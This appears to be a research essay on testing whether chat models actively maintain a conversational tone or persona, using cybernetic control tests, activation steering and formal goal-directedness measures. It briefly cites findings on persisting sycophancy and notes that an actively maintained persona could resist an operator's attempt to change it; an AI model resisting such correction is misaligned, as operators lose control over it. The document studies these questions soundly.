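# Testing whether a language model actively maintains a conversational state or merely continues it

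## The question and the terms it needs

A conversation with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, often settles into a recognisable conversational state. This state can be a tone, a topic, a persona or adherence to a task, as long as it can be measured and can last several turns. Some of these states return after a disturbance. The reason is not obvious, and it is easy to infer too much from the return.

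Suppose a user has spent ten turns planning a vegetable garden with a chat model, and the conversation has been calm and friendly. Then the user writes, "This is useless, you obviously know nothing about soil." The model apologises and asks which part of the advice went wrong. The user mentions clay, the model suggests compost, and three turns after the insult the conversation is as calm as before.

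Perhaps the calm came back because most of the transcript was calm. After ten friendly turns and one insult, a model that extends the transcript in the same style will produce more friendliness. Under this explanation, called *continuation*, the state lasts only because the transcript already contains it. The model would have continued a hostile state in the same way after ten hostile turns.

Alternatively, training may have left the model with a mild, courteous manner that it falls into from almost any beginning. The conversation would then return to that manner after the insult as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. In *passive attraction*, the model's fixed tendencies bring many conversations to the same state, and nothing in the model corrects departures from it.

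*Active maintenance* is the stronger claim that the model detects a departure from a target state and acts to reduce it, changing its method when needed. On this reading, the apology was an attempt to restore calm, and if it had failed, the model would have tried something else, such as a joke or a change of subject.

### What passes from one turn to the next

A chat model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. When the reply is finished, the software adds the user's next message after it, and the model uses the whole transcript as input for the next reply.

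Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, write this down as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The state *s* is the entire sequence of tokens in the context window, the longest stretch of text the model can take in. If *f*(*s*) is the distribution that the model computes from *s*, then

P(next state = *s* followed by token *v*) = *f*(*s*)[*v*].

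Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out to make room.

Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent. The weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout the conversation. Servers may store intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, but those results follow from the same tokens and add no information. Whatever lasts in a conversation must therefore be in the text or in tendencies fixed in the weights. The target of active maintenance would also have to be in one of those two places, and the model would have to detect the insult again each turn by reading the text.

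The term "transcript" has to include any earlier reasoning the model can still read, even if the user can't see it. Recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some Claude models can use their reasoning from earlier turns if the developer sends it back. So a hidden note that the user is upset and needs calming could shape the conversation for many turns.

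This arrangement lets experimenters restore a conversation to the same point repeatedly, or write the model's earlier replies themselves, which Anthropic expressly allows. However, on the models with preserved thinking, changing an earlier message can invalidate the reasoning that came after it, so an experimenter who edits one insult may also remove that reasoning.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) provides evidence that the text of the conversation matters a great deal. In its experiments, a false claim earlier in the conversation had put pressure on the model. Withdrawing the claim, or telling the model to start afresh, restored its normal behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Cutting, summarising or rebuilding the history worked much more reliably. We would expect this if the model merely continues the conversation, and it gives us reason to doubt that a model will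 correct itself once someone has pointed out the departure.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how much refusals, factual errors and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist across turns. They added the probability that a behaviour present in one turn recurs in the next to the probability that an absent behaviour stays absent. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across three open models and came close to 1.6 for refusals, and the effect weakened when consecutive questions had unrelated topics. But the main experiment placed similar questions next to each other. A run of similar dangerous questions would draw a run of refusals even from a model with no access to the history, so the questions themselves may explain some of the persistence.

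*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) suggests that the recurring motifs in models' accounts of themselves come from the weights. Researchers interviewed models about themselves, in some conditions as if in therapy, and scored the motifs in their answers. Asking every question in a fresh context hardly changed the total score (standardised difference 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). The motifs grew stronger over the interview when the history was kept, but they also appeared without it, so they must have come from the weights or from the questions themselves.

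### Why "it only predicts the next token" does not settle the matter

One might think that if a model only predicts the next token, as just described, any lasting conversational state must be mere continuation.

The phrase "predicts the next token" describes a model's output and leaves open how the model computes it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) answers a similar objection by pointing out that being "just" a bimetallic strip doesn't make a thermostat respond to temperature any less reliably. That is a reason not to dismiss a behavioural finding, but we still need an example to show that a next-token predictor could carry out a correcting process.

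Control engineering supplies one. A standard problem is to hold a system near zero while minimizing a cost function, even though random forces disturb the system and its sensors are noisy. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that for any tolerance, some transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can keep the system within that distance of the path it would follow under the best possible controller at all times. AL-Sunni, Bin Mohaya and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation*, trained such a controller. They taught one transformer to predict an optimal controller's next action from a short window of recent measurements, which is formally close to predicting the next token from recent text. On 28 simulated systems, the median value of the cost function was 0.4% above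 the optimum for systems in the training set, and 1.0% above it for new systems after a little further training.

Natangelo (2025) argues in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that models which rebuild their context from scratch at every call cannot sustain self-correction at any scale. In his hypothetical example, a patient reminds the model of a blood condition, and the model then suggests a second drug that is unsafe for the same reason. The argument is persuasive when the relevant text has dropped out of the context window or belongs to another session, but it seems too strong when the text is still in the window. The controller of AL-Sunni and colleagues also keeps no memory between steps, yet it continually corrects disturbances by rereading the record. However, it learned from expert controllers and outputs numbers, so it shows only that correction by sequence prediction is possible.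 It doesn't show whether training on text and conversation produces a similar ability.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a task closer to ordinary language. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. In Qwen-3 models, they found features, or patterns of internal activity, that represented "accountant". Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them when the model had chosen wrongly made "an" more likely. This shows that a representation of a later word was influencing the choice of an earlier one. Only models with 14 billion parameters or more chose the article reliably, and even large ones seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymes.

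Hanna and Ameisen also argue that reading a future word out of a model's activations doesn't prove that the model planned it. For example, a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable but has no plan. Testing for planning requires changing the representation and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. A claim that a model maintains a mood needs the same kind of test.

### States, trajectories and recovery

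The terms for these tests come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change step by step according to a rule. A *state* describes the system at one moment, and a *trajectory* is the path of the state over time. Zekri and colleagues use the token sequence as the state. This description is complete, but hardly any two conversations share the same sequence, so researchers track something coarser. *Chaos in reason* (2026) follows the model's internal activations from token to token. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, convert each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style.

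An *attractor* is a state that many trajectories end in, and its *basin* is the set of starting points that lead there. The marble's attractor is the bottom of the bowl, and its basin is the inside of the bowl. Ko and Geiping instead use "basin" for the regions where conversations end. Zekri and colleagues prove that a model left to generate forever settles into one fixed distribution over texts, whatever the prompt. This might seem to give every language model an attractor, but their bound on the speed of settling applies only after the model has generated at least a full context window of tokens, and most conversations end long before that.

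A *perturbation* is a deliberate disturbance of the conversation or the model's activations, made to see what happens next. *Recovery* is the return of the measured state afterwards, and it needs a precise criterion. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) scores mood on a scale where negative numbers are unpleasant, and defines recovery as the first turn after the lowest score where the score is above zero. In its 25-turn script, the user turns hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan attached an artificial mood variable to the model, and in the two settings where the mood recovered, it did so at turn 14 because the user's tone changed. The garden conversation has the same flaw, because the user dropped the quarrel and began talking about clay. A fair test would hold the user's later messages fixed, or at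 least neutral.

### Where the three explanations part

Even with a neutral user, watching the recovery is not enough. Let *x* be the calmness of a turn on a scale from 0 to 1, with the usual level at 0.8 and the insult bringing it down to 0.2. The simplest version of passive attraction has each turn close a fixed share of the gap to the usual level *m*:

*x*(next) = *m* + *a*(*x* − *m*), with *a* between 0 and 1.

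For active maintenance, let the model measure its distance from a target *r* and make a correction in proportion, −*k*(*x* − *r*). The next turn is then

*x*(next) = *x* − *k*(*x* − *r*) = *r* + (1 − *k*)(*x* − *r*).

With *m* = *r* and *a* = 1 − *k*, these are the same equation. If half the gap closes each turn, both give 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725. A crude form of continuation, where each new turn takes the average of all earlier ones, gives about 0.75 immediately and stays there. After three turns, nobody could tell these patterns apart in a real transcript, but the explanations predict different results when someone interferes.

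| Intervention | Continuation | Passive attraction | Active maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the ten calm turns as hostile ones | Hostility persists | Calm returns if the new start lies in the basin | Calm returns if the model can still bring it about |
| Forbid apologies and soothing phrases | No search for a substitute | Return slows or fails | The model finds another means |
| Repeat the insult every turn | Tone worsens as insults pile up | Tone settles below its usual level | Effort grows or the means change |
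| Alter the internal signal of a departure, leaving the text alone | No specific effect | No specific effect | Correction stops or aims elsewhere |

None of these is decisive alone, so the case for active maintenance has to rest on several interventions with consistent results. The simple correction rule above would also settle below its target under constant insults, so a shortfall does not rule out active maintenance. A model that switches from apologies to jokes may have two separate habits and no target. The explanations can also be true together, with habit setting the opening tone and the transcript preserving it.

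### What depends on the answer

Attributing a goal to a system partly means predicting that it will look for another route when the first is closed, and only active maintenance supports that prediction. Someone deploying a chat model with a set persona will want to know how long the persona will hold. If continuation keeps it in place, enough contrary text will replace it with another persona that is just as stable. Passive attraction would preserve it only while the conversational state stays within the basin. An actively maintained persona should be the hardest to dislodge, even for an operator with good reason to change it.

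Claims about what a model wants also depend on whether it actively maintains a conversational state or merely continues it. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* discusses conversations where two copies of Claude, left to themselves, drift into mystical gratitude. Its author thinks conversational dynamics are the most likely cause, which would make the state neutral for the models' welfare, whereas a real preference for the state could be a sign of positive welfare. One commenter saw evidence of such a preference in Claude's description of the transcripts as joyous. The reply was that calling a state joyous is different from steering a conversation towards it, and that it would be easy to construct many other states that Claude would describe the same way.

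## Cybernetic definitions of goal-directedness and the tests they imply

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, has long tried to distinguish steering towards a state from merely ending up in it. Its founders wanted to explain why a homing torpedo behaves purposefully and a clock does not, without attributing anything like a wish to either. Their definitions apply fairly well to conversations, and so do most of the tests that later writers based on them, but the most important test does not, for a reason specific to language models.

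### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by how an object and its surroundings affect each other, leaving aside the object's inner structure. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

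"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first defines behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as aiming at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. The paper admits that this definition is vague. It reserves the narrower term *teleological* for behaviour that depends on the margin of error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the goal. Engineers call this negative feedback, because signals from the goal hold back output that would otherwise overshoot it.

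A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets the definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition. The essay's most useful example for conversations is a snake striking at a frog. The strike has an aim but no feedback along the way, because it is too fast for anything the snake sees after launching it to change its course. A chat model might soothe an angry user in the same way, responding to an insult with an apology and then continuing regardless of whether the apology worked. One insult followed by one apology can't show whether this is happening, so we would need to see what the model does when the apology fails.

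Rosenblueth and colleagues also separated active behaviour, where the object supplies the energy for its own output, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. The marble in the bowl seems to be passive, since the push and gravity supply all its energy. But the distinction doesn't help with language models, because a data centre powers every token, whether the model is correcting a departure or just extending the text.

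In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an organism's essential variables, such as body temperature, within the limits it needs to survive. The target is therefore a range rather than a single value. A model that maintained calmness in this sense might not react to a mild insult, and an experimenter who used only mild insults would wrongly conclude that it was not maintaining calmness.

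Ashby also described a second, slower loop. When an essential variable leaves its range, the system changes how it reacts, at random if necessary, and keeps changing until the variable returns. He called this ultrastability and built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate it. The second loop shows that even a very simple mechanism can change its method when needed, which active maintenance requires.

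### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of goal-directedness that an observer could check. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports that both wanted one account to cover people, organisms without intentions, and inanimate machines. Nagel settled on two main signs, persistence and plasticity. *Persistence* means the system compensates for disturbances to keep heading for the goal. *Plasticity* means it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points.

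The textbook example is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90%. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. After the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the water content returns to normal.

In a conversation, plasticity can mean reaching the same state from different starting points or by different routes. We could begin the garden conversation with a rude user, a bored one, or a panicked one, and find that all three end in the same calm. That would show the first kind of plasticity, but passive attraction would produce the same result if the basin is wide. The second kind is the informative one, and we can test for it by keeping the insult the same, blocking the model's usual way back to calm, and checking whether it finds another.

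Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, go further and require that the action end either because the system has registered success or because it has given up for a reason that makes sense given the goal. By this standard, a model that is still apologising five turns after the user has cheered up looks more like it is acting out of habit than making a correction. They also describe goals as transient attractors, so calling a conversational state an "attractor" doesn't by itself imply that the model merely continues it.

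The biologist Ernst Mayr located goal-directedness in an evolved program rather than in behaviour. He held that the program encodes the goal, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. Nagel replied that nobody observes the program, so our judgements of goal-directedness must rest on something else. Okasha finds this unconvincing because how we detect a property is a separate question from what the property consists of. Persistence and plasticity could be good evidence of goal-directedness without being what it is. The same seems right for active maintenance, which is a claim about what happens inside the model. Some numerical measures for AI agents use only behaviour and score how well a goal predicts an agent's actions, but researchers can also examine a language model's internals, which Mayr and Nagel could not do with an animal's program.

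### The Test for the Controlled Variable

The psychologist William Powers turned these ideas into an experimental procedure. He thought of behaviour as a means of keeping some perceived quantity, the *controlled variable*, near a *reference value*, or set point. Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, explains how to find out whether a system is doing this:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
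2. Disturb that variable, and work out how far it should move if nothing opposes the disturbance.
3. Measure how far it actually moves. In a case of control, the change should be at least ten times smaller than expected.
4. Trace the opposition to the output of the system under test.
5. Block the system's perception of the variable and repeat the disturbance. If the opposition stops, the system was controlling the variable. If it continues, the guess was wrong, and something else explains the result.

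A successful test also reveals the reference value, which is the state towards which the system's actions always push the variable.

*You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) gives the example of a beaver building a dam. Perhaps the beaver is trying to silence the noise of running water. An experimenter can test this by playing the sound of water through a loudspeaker. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until it can't hear the sound, the result is consistent with this guess. In most psychology experiments, researchers look for an effect of the stimulus, but here the experimenter looks for the absence of an effect on the controlled variable, which is the noise level the beaver hears.

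A tester can misidentify the variable a system keeps constant if that variable usually changes along with another. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, who wrote about freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. Wright thought they do this to keep the light around them constant, although the benefit they get is a steady supply of oxygen. (Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators.) Light and oxygen vary together in a pond, so an experimenter has to use artificial light to separate them. In the garden conversation, calmness similarly varies with politeness and the user's approval of the advice. A user who swears happily about a huge crop of tomatoes is impolite but approves of the advice, while one who courteously mentions that the advice killed all the beans is polite but disapproves. If the model soothes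 only the second user, politeness is not the variable it maintains.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, demonstrates the test on people. A subject used a handle to move a cursor up and down a screen while a computer added a random disturbance that the subject could not see. Practised subjects asked to keep the cursor level with a row of dots did so to within about 2% of the full scale, and the handle's movements were an almost perfect mirror image of the disturbance.

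A later experiment used four cursors, each with its own disturbance and all moved by the one handle. The subject chose a cursor and held it steady. To identify it, Powers calculated how much each cursor would vary if the handle's movements were unrelated to its disturbance, and compared this with how much it actually varied. The chosen cursor stood out. Covering it with a strip of cardboard ended the subject's control of it, while covering the other three made no difference.

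In these experiments, the handle's position normally correlated with the disturbance at above 0.99, while the controlled cursor's correlation with either of them was normally below 0.1. Similarly, if a model controlled calmness very well, calmness would barely vary and would be nearly uncorrelated with the amount of soothing the model did. A researcher who searched transcripts for the variable that best predicts soothing would probably reject calmness, even though it is the variable the model controls.

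The opposite mistake is to take a strong response as a sign of control. Marken points out that an experiment that varies a stimulus and measures the response will find a relationship whether or not the response feeds back to correct anything. If a model apologizes at greater length after worse insults, the pattern fits a fixed habit just as well as active maintenance.

### What the size of a deviation shows

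The logic of the third step is easier to judge with numbers. Let *v* be the variable, *d* the disturbance, *o* the system's output and *r* the reference value. The disturbance and the output both act on the variable, and the output is proportional to the error:

*v* = *d* + *o*

*o* = *G*(*r* − *v*)

*G* is the gain, the amount of output per unit of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives *v* = *d* + *Gr* − *Gv*, and therefore

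*v* = (*d* + *Gr*) / (1 + *G*).

With a reference value of 0, a disturbance of 10 and a gain of 9, the variable moves by 10/(1 + 9) = 1, and the output is 9 × (0 − 1) = −9. Without opposition, the variable would have moved by 10, so a gain of 9 only just meets the standard of a tenfold reduction. Powers estimated that his subjects had gains of at least 30 or so, which leaves at most about 3% of the disturbance's effect. Principia Cybernetica's *Powers' Definition of Control* interprets gain as a combination of power and sensitivity, i.e. how much energy the system can use and how small an error it responds to.

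Now hang a weight on a spring. A spring of stiffness 10 under a force of 10 also moves by 1.

The spring is equivalent to two springs side by side, one of stiffness 1 and one of stiffness 9. With the weak spring alone, a force of 10 would move the end by 10. Adding the stiff one cuts the movement to 1, where the stiff spring pulls back with a force of 9. Its pull follows the equation *o* = *G*(*r* − *v*) exactly, with *G* = 9 and *r* = 0, so even careful measurements of *v* and *o* under a steady disturbance couldn't distinguish the stiff spring from the controller. The spring would pass the first four steps of the test, so a small deviation alone does not show control.

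A large deviation is more informative. Suppose the model copies half of the hostility present, so that *o* = 0.5*v*. Then *v* = 10 + 0.5*v*, which gives *v* = 20, so positive feedback has doubled the disturbance. Powers calculates that if the fraction rises to 0.9, the output adds nine times the original disturbance. Continuation would look like this if the model responded only to the latest turn. If the transcript also contains ten calm turns, continuation moves the conversation back towards calm, and the deviation could be small without any control.

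The equations also assume that the output and the variable affect each other simultaneously, while a conversation goes turn by turn. If the model computes its whole correction from the previous turn's error, again with a gain of 9, a variable that starts at 10 produces an output of −90, which moves the variable to −80. The next output is 720, which moves it to 730. Powers shows that a step-by-step loop like this breaks down at any gain of 1 or more, unless the output moves only a fraction of the way towards its newly computed value at each step. The best fraction is 1/(1 + *G*), here a tenth, which takes the variable straight from 10 to 1. With a twentieth, the variable goes 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and so on towards 1. With a fifth, it swings back and forth forever.

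Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same fault in patients with disease of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. A model that swung between grovelling and curtness might be a badly tuned controller, but the swings would not prove it, because a marble overshoots the bottom of its bowl without having a controller.

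To correct a mood smoothly over several turns, a model has to make a partial correction in each turn and build on the previous one. It could work out what the previous correction was only by reading its own last reply.

### The marble in the bowl

The spring is one of many systems that return to a resting state without aiming at it. Bedau makes the objection with a marble in a bowl. The marble shows plasticity because it returns to the bottom from any side, and persistence because it does so after every nudge, yet hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Nagel conceded that if such cases counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless. It is also easy to describe something in terms of ends. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel pointed out that we can state classical mechanics in teleological language by using extremal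 principles, which say that a system takes the path that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible.

Bedau rejects the idea that a system has a goal whenever someone takes an interest in where it ends up. I think he is right, because caring whether the marble gets back to the bottom doesn't give the marble a goal. A test for goals in conversation has to exclude cases like the marble, because the model behaves like one if passive attraction is the right explanation.

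Nagel himself replied by adding a condition from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing the system must be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and spread outwards as it speeds up, which reduces the steam. When the governor is not attached to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The marble fails this condition because its position in the bowl determines the force that pushes it back.

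Bedau tries several readings of this condition and finds a counterexample to each:

- The condition may require at least two independent variables. A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature has two, and still has no goal.
- It may require two independent restoring forces. A steel pendulum above a magnet has gravity and magnetism.
- The restoring forces may have to be coordinated as well. That excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the blood system, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other.
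- The restoring force may have to be independent of the disturbing force. Then nearly every real control system fails, since a control system works by making the two match.

Nagel's final version allows the two forces to match as long as the system's own organisation brings the match about. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl meets this condition too. If the bowl were smashed, the disturbance and the restoring force would no longer match, so the organisation of the bowl and marble must have made them match. He blames the definition's failure on the attempt to define goals in purely descriptive terms, with no reference to value.

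The smashed bowl seems to me to show less than this. Smashing it destroys what pushes the marble back, but nothing in the bowl measured where the marble was. If we slip off the belt that drives a Watt governor, the engine, valve and steam still work, and only the measurement of the engine's speed is missing. Engineers also emphasize measurement. In *Defining control*, Powers and Leach (1995) collected textbook definitions, one of which requires measuring a variable in order to control it. Another defines feedback control as an operation that reduces the difference between the output and a desired state, and does so "on the basis of this difference".

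So the fifth step of the test, blocking the sensor, is the best reply to the marble. In the example above, a sensor stuck at 0 would report no error, the output would fall to 0, and the variable would move by the full 10. A false reading is even more revealing than a missing one. If the sensor reports *v* + *b* instead of *v*, the equation becomes

*v* = (*d* + *G*(*r* − *b*)) / (1 + *G*).

If there is no disturbance, the gain is 9 and the reading is falsely 5 too high, the variable goes to −4.5. The system has moved a variable that was already on target away from it, as a thermostat lets a room go cold when a lamp warms its sensor. A spring can't do this because it has no reading to falsify.

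Another possible reply is to change what the output does. Powers changed how the handle moved the cursor, so that the same handle movement had three times as much effect at the edges of the screen as in the middle. Most subjects noticed nothing and controlled the cursor as well as before. He then reversed the handle's effect near the middle. A few people complained that the handle was broken, but they skipped quickly across the reversed region and did just as well on the other side.

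This is impressive in people, but it is weaker evidence in the simple controller. If the output has only half its usual effect, then *v* = *d* + *o*/2, so the variable moves by 1.8 instead of 1, and the output grows from −9 to about −16.4. A stiff spring whose pull reached the object at half strength would give the same figures, so the larger output need not mean that the system is trying harder.

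The intervention separates active maintenance from mere continuation more clearly when it completely blocks the usual way of maintaining the state. *The Study of Living Control Systems* retells William James's parable of iron filings and Romeo. Filings drawn toward a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo will find a way around or over a wall that separates him from Juliet. Marken, the book's author, objects to Rosenblueth and colleagues that aiming at a goal is not enough, since the filings appear to do that too. Ashby's homeostat behaved more like Romeo. When Ashby reversed one of its connections, so that its corrections made things worse, it switched to new settings until it was stable again. In a conversation, forbidding apologies acts like the wall by blocking the model's usual way of maintaining the state.

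A substitute for the apology could still be another habit, especially if the disturbance is familiar. One definition that Powers and Leach quote counts only unpredictable disturbances, because a designer can build in a remedy for a predictable one, and the system then doesn't need to measure anything. Insults are surely predictable in this sense, because a chat model's training data must contain many angry customers and apologetic replies. A user who gradually starts answering every question about compost in the style of a legal contract would be a better test, because the model is less likely to have a ready-made reply.

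### When the transcript is also the sensor

The cardboard strip worked because the cursor kept moving behind it, so the disturbance continued where the subject couldn't see it. This is hard to reproduce with a language model in a conversation, because the state we are interested in is a property of the transcript, and the model can observe that state only through the same transcript.

Suppose we delete the insult before the model replies, and the model goes on pleasantly about compost. Continuation, passive attraction and active maintenance all predict this reply, because there is nothing left to correct. We therefore can't conclude that the model stopped correcting because it couldn't detect the insult. Leaving the insult in the transcript but stopping the network from attending to it has the same problem, because words that no later computation can use can't affect the reply.

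The second step of the test also becomes harder. In the cursor experiments, the computer generated the disturbance, so experimenters could calculate the expected movement by addition. Nobody knows how calm a conversation would have been if the model had not opposed an insult. An experimenter could write neutral replies in the model's place and see how the conversation develops, but the result would depend on what counts as neutral.

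We need a disturbance whose source is outside the transcript. One option is a scripted partner that keeps pushing the conversation toward anger. The partner is a program that stores an anger level separately from the conversation. On every turn, it sets the level to 10 minus the score that a fixed rule gives the model's last reply, then writes a message expressing that level. If the model's replies regularly score 9, the anger stays at 1. The experimenter then has the program express every level in the same bland words, so the disturbance continues but the model can no longer see its effect.

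If the soothing stops and the anger climbs to 10, the model's soothing depended on information about the partner's mood. If the soothing continues, the model is probably just courteous to everyone. The first result would count against a fixed courteous manner, but it would not rule out the snake's kind of behaviour, where angry words trigger an apology and the outcome has no effect on what the model does next. To test for that, the experimenter can change the scoring rule halfway through so that apologies earn nothing, and see whether the model's responses change.

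A simpler script would fix all of the partner's messages in advance. This gives every model the same disturbance, and if the partner stays hostile throughout, it avoids the flaw in Subaharan's script. But it also removes the feedback loop, because nothing the model writes can affect the partner. The model can then stabilise only its own tone, which is again part of the transcript. A fixed script can still be a good test of continuation, but it is much worse at distinguishing passive attraction from active maintenance.

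The other way is to disturb the model's activations directly. In *activation steering*, an experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text, which can make a reply more hostile even when nobody has written anything hostile. The hostile words become part of the transcript, but the experimenter can replace them with neutral ones and leave the steering on. This comes close to the cardboard strip, because the disturbance continues after the evidence of it has been removed from the text.

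The three explanations predict different next replies. If the model merely continues the text, it should be more hostile with its own hostile words in view than with neutral words in their place. If it corrects departures that it reads in the text, it should be less hostile with those words in view, because it uses them to detect the departure. Under passive attraction, the choice of words should make little difference. A model could also both continue the text and correct departures. The two effects would then partly cancel, so a finding of no difference would be hard to interpret.

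Working inside the activations also lets us give the model a false reading of the user's mood. If some direction represents the user being upset, we could add it during a contented conversation about tomatoes and see whether the model starts to soothe a user who doesn't need it. But the result would be hard to interpret, because the same direction might produce soothing words directly, regardless of how the model represents the user's mood. Steering would then change the output while appearing to change the sensor.

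## Formal measures of goal-directedness in language models

The cybernetic tests depend heavily on the experimenter's judgement. Powers's rule that a controlled variable should move only a tenth as much as expected is a convention, and nobody has settled how many substitutes for an apology a model must try before its behaviour counts as plastic. AI researchers have since proposed definitions that give a definite answer or a number. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind worked on all three definitions below, but they measure different things. A chat model that keeps conversations calm could do well on one and badly on another.

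### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. Their contrasting example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not adapt to a wider one.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left once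 it has learned about the change, while a mouse with a habit of going right will keep going right.

Another intervention tests whether a state is a goal or only a means to one. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, because it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. Likewise, a model that soothes users only to win approval for its advice should stop soothing a user who enjoys a heated argument and approves of the advice anyway.

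The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if the real goal is missing from those variables, their procedure will label the causes of that goal as goals. If a model keeps a conversation calm as a means to approval, an experimenter who recorded calm but not approval could therefore conclude that calm is itself the model's goal.

This standard is stricter than the cybernetic one. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, an ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the heater would have built the thermostat differently. They take the same view of most policies learned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which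 don't change unless someone retrains them.

Although a language model's weights are frozen, it can adapt within a single conversation if we treat each turn as a trial and the transcript as the memory of earlier trials. Active maintenance requires this kind of adaptation. If only the training process adapted, and it gave the model a soothing manner because raters liked it, the result is closer to passive attraction.

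### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The paper considers a family of agents that pursue the same goal with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. A system's score is how much better the best-fitting agent predicts its choices than random guessing does. The paper calls this score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), because entropy is a measure of randomness.

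For a single choice, the family has the form

*π*<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> exp(*β* E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]).

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is its choice, and the utility function *U* assigns a number to each outcome. The parameter *β* sets how reliably the imagined agent picks the better option. With *n* options, the score is

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[log *π*<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

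where the outer average is over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees the cheese on its left or right, equally often, and heads towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best fit is *β* = log 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of heading for the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always runs away from it, because *β* can be negative.

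The score depends on the situation as well as on the mouse. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse with a habit of turning right would score 0.69. If the cheese were on each side equally often, the same mouse would score 0, because no value of *β* predicts its turns better than a coin toss. Similarly, if a model habitually apologises to everyone and apologies calm every user in the experiment, the goal of calming users will predict its behaviour perfectly. To distinguish the habit from the goal, the experiment should include users whose earlier messages make clear that apologies irritate them.

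MacDermott and colleagues also tested how the size of the target affects the score. In a small simulated grid with a cliff, they extended the goal from one square to as many as four squares along each of two edges. The optimal policies' scores for these goals fell as the goals became easier, because doing well on an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Calm is probably a large target. If almost any polite reply keeps a conversation about compost calm, we learn little about what the model is aiming at from the conversation staying calm.

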